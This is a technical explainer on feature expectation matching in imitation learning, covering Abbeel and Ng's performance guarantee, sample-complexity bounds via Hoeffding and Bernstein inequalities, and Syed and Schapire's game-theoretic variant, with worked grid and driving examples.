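# Performance guarantees and sample complexity of feature expectation matching

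## The learning problem and what is being guaranteed

Feature expectation matching is a method of imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from an expert's demonstrations. The designer first lists measurable properties, called features, of the situations that can arise in a task. For a car, one feature might equal 1 when the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. The learner totals each feature over the expert's demonstrations, counting later moments a little less than earlier ones, and then looks for a behaviour that produces the same totals on average. If the expert's goal is some weighted sum of the features, a learner with the same totals does as well as the expert, and nobody has to find out the weights.

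With a limited number of demonstrations, the totals agree only approximately. The theory therefore concerns how much performance the learner can lose and how many demonstrations keep that loss small.

### Where the question came from

Abbeel and Ng (2004) proposed the method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with highway driving in mind. Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a system to act over many steps, and it starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. A driver weighs following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function has to put an exact number on each of these, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could do so, even though both could drive. Engineers instead adjusted the numbers by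 hand until the car behaved as they wanted, which Abbeel and Ng considered a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning.

Researchers have continued to design driving rewards by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and wrote to researchers to ask how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process had written a linear reward and then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, still describe driving rewards as generally hand-crafted from expert intuition.

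Abbeel and Ng also assume a linear reward, but they ask the designer only for its terms and use demonstrations in place of the weights. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* restates their premise that people usually find it much easier to name what a reward depends on than to write the reward itself.

A simpler approach is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to fit a rule that predicts the expert's action in each state. Its main weakness, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), is that small prediction errors carry the learner into states that the expert rarely or never visited. The learner has little to copy there, and the errors compound. Abbeel and Ng point out that replaying a whole recorded drive is no better on a highway, because the traffic is different each time.

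Their driving test used a simulator with 15 features for lane position and the distance to the nearest car. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style whose aim was to hit as many cars as possible. In every style, the learner's driving looked like the expert's. In the "nice" style, both spent about 60% of the time in the right lane. The nasty style matched less closely, with the expert in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learner 32%, though their collision figures were similar (12% and 13%). Since nobody had specified a true reward for any of the styles, the experiment could not measure how much value the learner lost. That loss can only be bounded mathematically or measured in a test environment with a reward that the experimenter knows and the learner doesn't.

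### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a task as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Abbeel and Ng remove the reward and write what remains as MDP\R. The learner knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator, but does not know what the expert is trying to achieve.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The value V(π) of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards from a random initial state. If the reward never exceeds 1 per step, the value cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. It is roughly the number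 of steps that matter to the value, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

There are k features. In state s they form a vector φ(s) of k numbers, each between 0 and 1. The reward is linear if

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

for some fixed weight vector w, which the learner does not know. A weight can be negative, as one would expect for collisions. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Features of state-action pairs work in the same way as features of states.

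In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) allow the features to be either hand-designed reward terms or representations from a pretrained model. The true reward may not equal any weighted sum of these features. The representation error ε_R is the largest difference, in any state, between the true reward and the best weighted sum. It is zero when the true reward is exactly linear in the features.

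A demonstration is the sequence of states the expert visits in one run of the task. The learner receives m independently drawn demonstrations. The expert's policy, π_E, need not be optimal for the true reward.

### Value as a weighted sum

The method rests on a short calculation. Write s₀, s₁, s₂, … for the states that a policy π visits. By definition,

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …].

Substituting the linear reward gives

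V(π) = E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + γ² w·φ(s₂) + …].

The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they come out of both the sum and the expectation:

V(π) = w·E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …] = w·μ(π).

The entries of the vector μ(π), one per feature, are called the feature expectations of π. Syed and Schapire call this name a "(somewhat misleading) abbreviation", since each entry is a feature's expected, discounted total over the whole run, not its expected value at one moment.

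In this formula, the k numbers in μ(π) capture everything about π that affects its value, and w captures the expert's goal. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same value under every linear reward, even if they behave differently.

When each feature marks one state, μ(π) lists how much discounted time the policy spends in each state, which is called the policy's occupancy measure. Some authors, including Chi and colleagues, multiply it by 1−γ so that it sums to 1. With fewer features than states, μ(π) is a coarser summary of the same information.

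### Two states by hand

An example world has two states and γ = 0.9. The first state has features (1, 0) and the second has features (0, 1). Every run starts in the first state, and at each step the agent either stays or moves to the other state.

A policy that always stays collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 units of the first feature and none of the second, so μ = (10, 0). A policy that always moves is in the first state at steps 0, 2, 4, …, which gives 1/(1−0.81) ≈ 5.26 units of the first feature, and in the second state at the odd steps, which gives 0.9/(1−0.81) ≈ 4.74 units of the second. A policy that moves once and then stays collects 1 unit of the first feature and 9 of the second.

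| Policy | μ | Value if w = (0.7, 0.3) | Value if w = (0.3, 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stay | (10, 0) | 7 | 3 |
| Alternate | (5.26, 4.74) | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Move once, then stay | (1, 9) | 3.4 | 6.6 |

Changing the weights reverses the ranking of the policies but does not change the μ column. The learner can estimate the expert's μ from demonstrations without knowing the weights.

A mixed policy picks one of several policies at random at the start of a run and follows it to the end. Its feature expectations are the average of theirs, weighted by the probabilities of picking them. In the example, suppose the expert alternates, and the learner has only found "always stay" and "move once, then stay". If the learner picks "always stay" with probability 0.474 and the other policy with probability 0.526, its feature expectations are (5.26, 4.74), the same as the expert's. It therefore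 earns what the expert earns for any w, even though it never alternates. Mixing lets the learner match any weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies it has already found. As Syed and Schapire note, though, the best mixed policy is worth no more than the best ordinary one.

### Measuring how far apart two vectors are

Real estimates of μ are never exact, so we need a way to measure the size of an error. For example, the feature expectations of "always stay" and "alternate" differ by (4.74, −4.74), and there are three common ways to reduce this difference to one number.

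- The 1-norm adds up the absolute entries: 4.74 + 4.74 ≈ 9.47.
- The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length: √(4.74² + 4.74²) ≈ 6.70.
- The ∞-norm takes the largest absolute entry: 4.74.

The weight vector (0.7, 0.3) has a 1-norm of 1, a 2-norm of about 0.76 and an ∞-norm of 0.7. For any vector, the ∞-norm is at most the 2-norm, which is at most the 1-norm. The gaps between them can grow with the number of entries, so it matters which norm a theorem uses.

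Abbeel and Ng require the weight vector w to have a 1-norm of at most 1. Gammelli and colleagues restate the theory with a 2-norm of at most 1, saying that this keeps the reward below 1. That isn't always true when features lie between 0 and 1. For example, 64 weights of 1/8 each have a 2-norm of exactly 1, but they give a reward of 8 in a state where all 64 features equal 1. From here on, w has a 1-norm of at most 1 unless stated otherwise.

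### The form of the guarantee

The performance gap is the expert's value minus the learner's value under the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's main result on demonstrations bounds this gap. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner's value is within ε of the expert's for every allowed weight vector. The user chooses both the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ.

The probability is over the random draw of demonstrations. In the two-state world, an expert who always alternates produces the same run every time, so one demonstration reveals μ(π_E) completely. If the expert instead follows the mixed policy from above, a single demonstration has feature totals of either (10, 0) or (1, 9), neither of which is close to the expert's average of (5.26, 4.74). Only an average over several runs comes near it, and an unlucky batch can still give a poor estimate. The guarantee bounds the probability of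 such a batch by δ.

The guarantee is demanding because it must hold for every allowed weight vector, and the gap between expert and learner depends on the weights. Suppose the expert always stays and the learner alternates. The gap is about 1.9 under w = (0.7, 0.3), 4.7 under (1, 0), zero under (0.5, 0.5), and −4.7 under (0, 1), where the learner does better than the expert. Nobody knows the true w, so a guarantee for one particular w would be of little use. Instead, the learner produces one policy from one batch of demonstrations, and outside the unlucky event that policy is good enough for every allowed w. This is possible because a short inequality bounds the gap in value by the distance between the two μ vectors.

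The guarantee compares the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy. Abbeel and Ng state their theorem as a lower bound on the learner's value, but matching the expert's feature expectations also limits how far the learner can exceed the expert. Syed and Schapire observe that the learner will do almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly, so a learner that imitates a mediocre driver will also be mediocre.

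The guarantee also does not ensure that the learner will recover w, because many weight vectors can explain the same behaviour. For example, Gammelli and colleagues point out that w = 0 makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm produces weight vectors as it runs, which is why their title includes the term "inverse reinforcement learning" (inferring a reward from behaviour), but the guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations.

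The sample complexity is the number m of expert demonstrations that suffices for a given ε and δ. Expert demonstrations are costly, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still describe the number needed as a central question in imitation learning.

### A set of numbers to work with

Abbeel and Ng's other experiment uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells. The learner tries to move in one of the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it makes a random move instead. Each region has one feature, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, so k = 64. A few regions have a positive reward, and the learner doesn't know which. The discount factor is γ = 0.99.

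At every step exactly one of the 64 features equals 1, so the entries of μ(π) add up to 1/(1−0.99) = 100, just as they added up to 10 in the two-state world. They show how the policy divides its discounted time among the regions. The largest possible value under any allowed reward is also 100. With this discount factor, a reward 100 steps ahead still has 37% of its full weight, and the weight first falls below 1% at step 459.

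Suppose also that the accuracy is ε = 10 and the failure probability is δ = 0.05. How strict ε is depends on the scale of the values. Here, the learner may fall short of the expert by at most a tenth of the maximum value, and this bound may fail for at most one in twenty batches of demonstrations.

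## Why matching features bounds the performance gap

If the learner's feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's in the 2-norm, its value lies within ε of the expert's value. Abbeel and Ng prove this in a few lines of algebra, without probability. The proof assumes that the expert's feature expectations, μ(π_E) or μ_E for short, are known, but in practice the learner must estimate them from demonstrations.

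### The inequality

Let π be the learner's policy, let w be any weight vector with a 1-norm of at most 1, and let ‖·‖₂ stand for the 2-norm. Then

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

= |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂

≤ 1 × ε = ε.

Because the reward is linear, each value has the form w·μ, so the difference between two values is w·(μ₁ − μ₂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of this difference is at most the length of w times the length of μ₁ − μ₂. This holds because a·b equals the product of the lengths of a and b times the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine lies between −1 and 1.

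The last step needs ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, which follows from the limit on the 1-norm because the 2-norm never exceeds the 1-norm.

In the two-state world, suppose again that the expert always stays and the learner alternates. Their feature expectations are 6.70 apart in the 2-norm, so no allowed reward can produce a gap of more than 6.70. For w = (0.7, 0.3), whose 2-norm is 0.76, the bound is 0.76 × 6.70 ≈ 5.1. The actual gap is only 1.9 because w points in a rather different direction from μ(π) − μ_E.

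In the grid with 64 regions and ε = 10, a learner meets the condition if it spends 7 discounted steps too many in one region, 7 too few in another, and the right number in each of the others, because √(7² + 7²) ≈ 9.9. The most it can lose is 7, which happens when the reward puts all its weight on the region where it spends too few steps.

### One policy for every weight vector

The distance ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ does not depend on w, so a single policy can be good enough for every allowed reward. The list of policies that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds has a weaker property. When the algorithm stops, for each allowed w, at least one policy on the list earns at most ε less than the expert. But w is unknown, so we don't know which policy to choose. Suppose the expert alternates and the list consists of "always stay" and "move once, then stay". One of these beats the expert under (0.7, 0.3) and the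 other beats it under (0.3, 0.7), but the wrong choice earns 1.7 less than the expert in the first case and 1.9 less in the second.

Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can test the policies by hand, at most k + 1 of them (65 in the grid), and keep one that behaves acceptably. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies so that the average of their feature expectations comes within ε of μ_E. The inequality then applies to the mixture, whatever w is.

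The weights the algorithm produces along the way come with no guarantee. In one version of the algorithm, the learner starts with some policy, subtracts that policy's feature expectations from μ_E, and uses the result as the weight vector for the next round of reinforcement learning. If the expert alternates and the learner starts with "always stay", this vector is (5.26, 4.74) − (10, 0) = (−4.74, 4.74). The best policy for it is "move once, then stay". A mixture of the two policies matches the expert's feature expectations exactly, and the algorithm stops.

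The only weights the algorithm found penalise the first state, where the expert spends slightly more than half its discounted time. These weights describe the learner's remaining error, not the expert's goal. If the true weights are (0.7, 0.3), the mixture earns 5.1, the same as the expert. Optimising the learned weights as if they were the true reward would produce the policy "move once, then stay", which earns 3.4 under the true weights.

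Abbeel and Ng say that their theory guarantees nothing about the learned weights, but they note that the weights can still look sensible. For the "nice" driving style, their algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077, the right lane 0.032 and each of the other two lanes about 0.008, which fits a careful driver who prefers the right lane.

### The average return, not its spread

The mixture earns 5.1 on average under (0.7, 0.3), but a single run earns 7 with probability 0.474 and 3.4 otherwise. The alternating expert earns 5.1 every time. The inequality bounds only the difference in V(π), which is an expectation. Where a bad run does lasting harm, as in driving or finance, the variation between runs may matter more than the average.

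In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ask the learner to match the expert's whole distribution of returns. They measure the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in returns that turns one policy's distribution into the other's. Under (0.7, 0.3), the distance between the mixture and the alternating expert is about 1.8.

A policy that chooses its action from only the current state and time step can reproduce the average time any expert spends in each state-action pair, so it can match any expert's average return without memory. Matching the distribution of returns can require memory, even in very short tasks. Lazzati and Metelli construct a three-step task, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, in which the expert uses memory and every memoryless policy misses the expert's return distribution by at least 0.5.

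For rewards that are linear in known features, they sketch a remedy in which the learner keeps a running total of each feature. At each step, it chooses each action as often as the expert does at that step with the same state and totals. It follows by induction that the state and totals have the same joint distribution as under the expert at every step. The return is the dot product of the weights w and the final totals, so its distribution also matches the expert's for every w.

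Lazzati and Metelli allow the weights to change from step to step. The argument holds for the fixed weights used here but not for changing weights, because the final totals don't determine the return if the weights have changed along the way.

This approach requires memory, and the number of possible totals may be huge. Rounding the features to a grid reduces that number but adds an error that shrinks with the grid's spacing. The amount of data needed depends heavily on whether the learner knows the transition probabilities. If it does, and the true reward is one of d known candidates, about (H²/ε²) ln(d/δ) demonstrations of H steps each are enough. If it does not, the paper's bound contains a factor of 1/ε^(2+d), which grows rapidly with d.

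They also ran simulations on 50 small random tasks of five steps each, with a known reward and experts that used memory. After 10,000 demonstrations, ordinary behavioural cloning was off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.005 for a version that tracked the reward so far. When the expert had no memory, ordinary cloning did slightly better than the version with memory. Tracking the reward therefore helps mainly with experts who react to how the run has gone, which human experts plausibly do.

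### A worst case over a class of rewards

Feature matching can also be described without mentioning features. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, start from a class 𝓡 of possible rewards and ask how badly the learner could do compared with the expert if an opponent picked the reward:

D(π) = the largest value of V_r(π_E) − V_r(π) over all rewards r in 𝓡,

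where V_r is the value under reward r. (They work with costs instead of rewards, which only flips the sign.) If the true reward belongs to 𝓡, the performance gap cannot exceed D(π).

Statisticians call this kind of quantity an integral probability metric. For a given class of functions, it is the largest absolute difference between a function's average under one probability distribution and its average under another. In imitation learning, the two distributions are over the expert's runs and the learner's runs, and each function gives a run's total discounted reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave out the absolute value, as D(π) does. This changes nothing if the class is symmetric, meaning it contains −r whenever it contains r.

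For linear rewards whose weights have a 2-norm of at most 1, Ho and colleagues show that D(π) is exactly ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the gap cannot exceed this value, and it equals this value when the weight vector has length 1 and points from μ(π) towards μ_E. If the expert always stays and the learner alternates, that vector is (0.71, −0.71) and the gap is 6.70.

But the 1-norm of that vector is 1.41, so Abbeel and Ng's assumption excludes it. When the 1-norm is at most 1, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature with the largest mismatch, and the worst gap is 4.74. The 2-norm in the proof therefore gives a looser bound than necessary for the rewards that Abbeel and Ng consider.

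*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to a large family of imitation methods. It treats imitation as a game in which the learner picks a policy and a discriminator picks the function that best distinguishes the learner's runs from the expert's. The bounds depend only on how close the learner comes to solving the game, not on which algorithm it uses. A practical drawback is that a fixed set of expert recordings is not enough, because someone has to run the learner's policy in the environment or a simulator to see what it accumulates.

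The choice of reward class is a trade-off. If each of the 16,384 cells in the grid could have its own reward, the learner would have to match the expert's discounted time in every cell. With one feature per region, it has to match only the total for each of the 64 regions, and can divide that time among the cells in a region in any way. But the guarantee then covers only rewards that are constant within each region.

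A more demanding approach is to make the learner's whole distribution of runs resemble the expert's. This also bounds the performance gap, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that the bound can be vacuous if no policy available to the learner produces runs like the expert's. The worst-case bound does not have this problem, provided the true reward is in the class, because a learner can match the feature totals while behaving quite differently from the expert.

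### Why a bad expert produces a bad learner

The inequality limits the gap in both directions, so a learner that closely matches a poor expert also performs poorly. Suppose the expert earns 40 in the grid and the best policy earns 90. With ε = 10, a learner that satisfies the inequality earns between 30 and 50. In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving styles, the demonstrator drove off the road on the right and came back only in order to hit cars in the right lane. The demonstrator collided 6.0% of the time and the learner 5.7%.

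The symmetry of Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards caps the learner's value. The class contains both a reward that penalises collisions and the opposite reward, so a learner that collides less often than the expert gains under one and loses the same amount under the other. To do well under both, it has to match the expert's collision rate.

In Swamy and colleagues' terms, the game has value zero whenever the class is symmetric and the learner can play the expert's policy. The learner can hold the discriminator to zero by copying the expert. The discriminator can always get at least zero, because if some function gives it a negative score, the negated function, which is also in the class, gives it a positive one.

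### Doing better when the signs are known

Often the designer does know that collisions are bad, even without knowing how bad. Syed and Schapire make use of this. They define each feature so that more of it is better, for example "not touching another car", and require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. They then look for the mixed policy ψ that does best compared with the expert under the least favourable weights:

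v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The least favourable w puts all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least over the expert, so v* is the largest improvement the learner can make on every feature at once. Suppose the expert has feature expectations (40, 60), and the learner can choose between (50, 65) and (70, 61). The improvements are (10, 5) and (30, 1). Under the rule, the learner chooses (50, 65), because it guarantees a gain of 5 whatever the weights are, while (70, 61) guarantees only 1. A mixture of the two would guarantee less than 5.

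With probability at least 1 − δ, given enough demonstrations and rounds of computation, the policy that Syed and Schapire's algorithm returns satisfies

V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε.

There is no upper limit on V(ψ), and v* is never negative. Copying the expert's policy would score zero, but the learner may not be able to, because the expert may act at random and Syed and Schapire allow only mixtures of deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state. They instead use von Neumann's minmax theorem, which lets them swap the order of the two choices without changing v*, so that the opponent commits to w first and the learner responds. Once w is fixed, the learner faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward, which always has an optimal deterministic policy. This policy earns at least as much as the expert's, so the learner can score zero or more against every w, and v* ≥ 0.

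However, v* can easily be exactly zero. In the 64-region grid, the feature expectations of every policy add up to 100, so the learner cannot gain time in one region without losing it in another. No policy can therefore beat the expert on every feature, so v* is zero and knowing the signs adds nothing to the guarantee. The same happens if the designer is unsure of the signs and lists each feature together with its negative.

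Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway with three features. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1. They used a "fast" expert, which drove at top speed and ignored collisions, and a "bad" expert, which drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and also ran it without an expert.

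| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

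Feature matching reproduced both experts, including their faults. Syed and Schapire's algorithm more than halved the fast expert's collisions, which is better than the theorem guarantees. The fast expert already drove at the highest possible speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on those features, and v* was zero. A policy that collided as often as the expert would also have satisfied the bound.

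The bad expert left room for improvement on all three features, so v* was positive. The resulting driver has the same table entries as the driver trained with no expert, which suggests that the improvement came from the signs of the features rather than the demonstrations. The experiment is small, and Syed and Schapire report single figures without error bars.

Syed and Schapire's guarantee depends on the designer correctly marking each feature as good or bad. It does not limit how much the learner collects of a feature marked as good. If that feature is in fact harmful, the learner may collect far more of it than the expert did and perform worse than the expert by much more than ε. Feature matching does not need these labels, because it keeps the total of every feature close to the expert's.

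## How many demonstrations are enough

The inequality in the last section compares the learner with μ_E, the expert's true feature expectations. The learner never sees μ_E. It has m demonstrations, and the natural estimate is the average of their feature totals, written μ̂_E. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner's value comes within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1−δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

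For the 64-region grid, ε(1−γ) is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and ln(2k/δ) is ln 2,560 ≈ 7.85. The formula therefore requires 12,800 × 7.85 ≈ 100,000 demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's experiment on such a grid, a few demonstrations were nearly enough. Part of the discrepancy arises because the guarantee covers every allowed reward, but a factor of 64 comes from one avoidable step in the proof.

### The proof

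The proof allows an error of ε/2 in the estimate and another ε/2 for the learner's failure to match the estimate exactly.

Start with a single region of the grid. A demonstration's discounted total for that region lies between 0 and 100, so multiplying it by 1−γ gives a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard result about averages of independent, bounded random numbers. It limits the probability that the average of m such numbers misses its true mean by more than some tolerance τ:

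P(error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m).

The bound assumes only that the expert's demonstrations are independent and their feature totals are bounded. Because the number of demonstrations, m, appears only in the product τ²m, halving the tolerance τ requires four times as many demonstrations.

The estimate has to be good for all k features at once. The union bound takes care of this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any feature misses by more than τ is therefore at most

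2k exp(−2τ²m).

This holds even if the features aren't independent. In the grid they are dependent, because a run that spends more time in one region spends less in the others.

So far the proof limits the largest error in any entry, the ∞-norm of μ̂_E − μ_E, but the inequality from the last section uses the 2-norm. If each of a vector's k entries is at most a in absolute value, its length is at most √(k × a²) = √k × a. To keep the 2-norm below ε/2, Abbeel and Ng therefore require every entry to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). In the grid this is 10/16 = 0.625, so the estimate of the expert's discounted time in every region must be accurate to within 0.625 steps out of 100. The corresponding tolerance is τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k) = 0.00625.

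Setting 2k exp(−2τ²m) equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²) = 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

which is the number in the theorem.

It remains to connect the learner to the expert. The algorithm runs until its mixed policy π has feature expectations within ε/2 of the estimate. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ̂_E‖₂ + ‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

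The inequality from the last section then bounds the gap in value by ε for every allowed w.

The estimate may not be the feature expectations of any policy. Suppose a world has two states, γ = 0.9, and a coin flip, not the agent, decides which state the agent occupies for the whole run. Every policy then has μ = (5, 5). If three of four demonstrations land in the first state, the estimate is (7.5, 2.5), which no policy can match. Abbeel and Ng's conference paper gives the full proof only for estimates that some mixed policy attains, and leaves the other case to a longer version. The result still holds because the expert's μ_E is attainable. If μ_E is within ε/2 of the estimate, then so is the attainable point nearest the estimate.

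In this formula, the number of demonstrations grows much faster with accuracy than with confidence. Halving ε quadruples it, whereas cutting the failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 raises it by about half. Doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles the number of demonstrations.

### Where the factor k comes from

The factor k is the square of the √k in the step from the ∞-norm to the 2-norm. That step is unnecessary. Abbeel and Ng already assume that the weights have a 1-norm of at most 1, and for any error vector x,

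|w·x| ≤ |w₁||x₁| + … + |w_k||x_k| ≤ ‖w‖₁ × ‖x‖_∞.

The ∞-norm of the error therefore directly bounds the gap in value. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) uses the same pairing to tighten Abbeel and Ng's inequality when μ_E is known.

With this change, each entry needs to be accurate only to within ε/2, which is 5 discounted steps in the grid instead of 0.625. The tolerance becomes τ = (1−γ)ε/2 = 0.05, and the same algebra gives

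m ≥ 2/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ) = 200 × 7.85 ≈ 1,570.

With 1,570 demonstrations, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of an error above 5 in a given region is at most 2 exp(−7.85) ≈ 0.00078. Adding this bound over all 64 regions shows that the probability of an error above 5 in at least one of them is at most about 0.05.

The number of features now appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 64 features to 640 raises the number of demonstrations required from 1,570 to 2,030, while Abbeel and Ng's formula goes from 100,000 to 1.3 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shorter derivation, with a separate term for the part of each run cut off when the recording stops.

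The logarithm comes from the number of rewards the guarantee has to cover. The allowed weight vectors form a solid with 2k corners, and at each corner a single feature has weight 1 or −1. A linear function on this solid is largest at a corner, so a guarantee that holds for those 2k rewards holds for all the allowed rewards. The number of demonstrations needed to cover all 2k corners grows with the logarithm of 2k. A similar dependence appears in work on language models. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* studies a system that learns to answer questions from examples of correct answers, as in supervised fine-tuning. Its method, which is similar to Syed and Schapire's, needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, where a reward specifies which answers are correct.

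### Syed and Schapire's count

Syed and Schapire had already published a count without the factor k, as part of the guarantee for their game-playing algorithm:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

This formula has the same form as the one above, but it replaces ε with ε′, which is at most ε/3 even when every other source of error is zero. The estimate's error takes up two thirds of ε because it enters the proof twice, once when the algorithm plays against μ̂_E instead of μ_E and once when the result is translated back to μ_E. The remaining third covers the error from stopping the algorithm after a finite number of rounds. In the running example, ε′ = 3.33 and the formula gives about 14,100 demonstrations.

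That is nine times 1,570, and the difference comes entirely from two choices in the analysis that are unrelated to how hard the grid is to learn. Syed and Schapire let features range from −1 to 1, which doubles the range of the totals and so quadruples the number of demonstrations that Hoeffding's inequality requires. Allowing ε/3 for the error in the estimate instead of ε/2 multiplies the number by another 9/4.

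Syed and Schapire did not present the lower count as an advantage of their algorithm. They wrote that they believed the analysis behind it also applied to Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm (the version that needs no quadratic-program solver to choose its weights), and cited a personal communication from Abbeel. Brown and Niekum later stated as fact that it applies.

If some mixed policy attains the estimate, the projection algorithm stops within ε/2 of it in the 2-norm, and therefore also in the ∞-norm. If no mixed policy attains it, the algorithm approaches the attainable point nearest to the estimate in the 2-norm, which can be poor on a single feature. With 64 features, that point's error on one feature can be as much as 4.5 times the largest error in the estimate, while the short proof allows for only twice that error. A learner that minimises the ∞-norm distance to the estimate avoids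 this problem.

The two algorithms also differ by a factor of k in computing time. Both work in rounds, each of which solves a reinforcement learning problem for one set of weights. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds grows like k ln k, and Syed and Schapire's like ln k. For the numbers in the running example, the formulas in the two papers give about 260,000 and 17,000 rounds. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) trace the improvement to the choice of norm, as with the demonstrations, because Syed and Schapire's method measures distances between weight vectors in the 1-norm, which suits weights that add up to 1. More rounds require more computation but no further demonstrations, and the bounds on them are also pessimistic, as Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30 rounds.

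### Replacing the number of features by the variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each feature's total, so it gives the same bound on the number of demonstrations whether the expert's runs are nearly identical or very different, even though an expert with nearly identical runs is easier to estimate.

The average squared 2-norm distance between the estimate and μ_E is exactly V/m, where V is the sum of the variances of the k feature totals. In the grid, the 64 totals of a run are never negative and add up to 100, so their vector has length at most 100, and V is at most 100² = 10,000. With 1,570 demonstrations, the typical distance is therefore at most 100/√1,570 ≈ 2.5. The √k conversion gives a much larger bound, 8 × 5 = 40, because it covers the case where all 64 entries have the largest permitted error at once. Some error vectors do reach that bound, but they are very unlikely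 here.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this idea into a guarantee. In their Theorem G.1, the learner picks the policy whose feature expectations are closest to the estimate. If the weights have a 2-norm of at most 1, then with probability at least 1−δ

gap ≤ 2 × [√(2V ln(2/δ)/m) + 4B ln(2/δ)/m],

where B is the greatest possible length of a run's vector of feature totals. (The theorem has a further term for methods that encourage the learner to act randomly, which is zero here.) The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a vector form of Bernstein's inequality, which takes account of variance. This treats the k errors as one vector, so it needs no union bound, and the logarithm shrinks from ln(2k/δ) = 7.85 to ln(2/δ) = 3.69. The 2 in front of the bracket has the same origin as the halving of ε in the earlier proof: the error in the estimate counts once between the expert and the estimate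 and again between the estimate and the learner.

For the grid, B = 100. In the worst case V = 10,000, and the condition becomes

2 × [272/√m + 1,476/m] ≤ 10,

which holds from about m = 3,500. An expert that picks one region at random before each run and spends the whole run there comes close to this worst case. More consistent experts need fewer demonstrations:

| Sum of variances V | Demonstrations for ε = 10 |
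| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 770 |
| 100 | 400 |
| 0 | 300 |

The last row shows the limit of this approach. An expert with V = 0 produces the same totals every time, so one demonstration would be enough, but the term with B does not shrink with the variance. The approach is also hard to apply in practice because nobody knows V before collecting the demonstrations.

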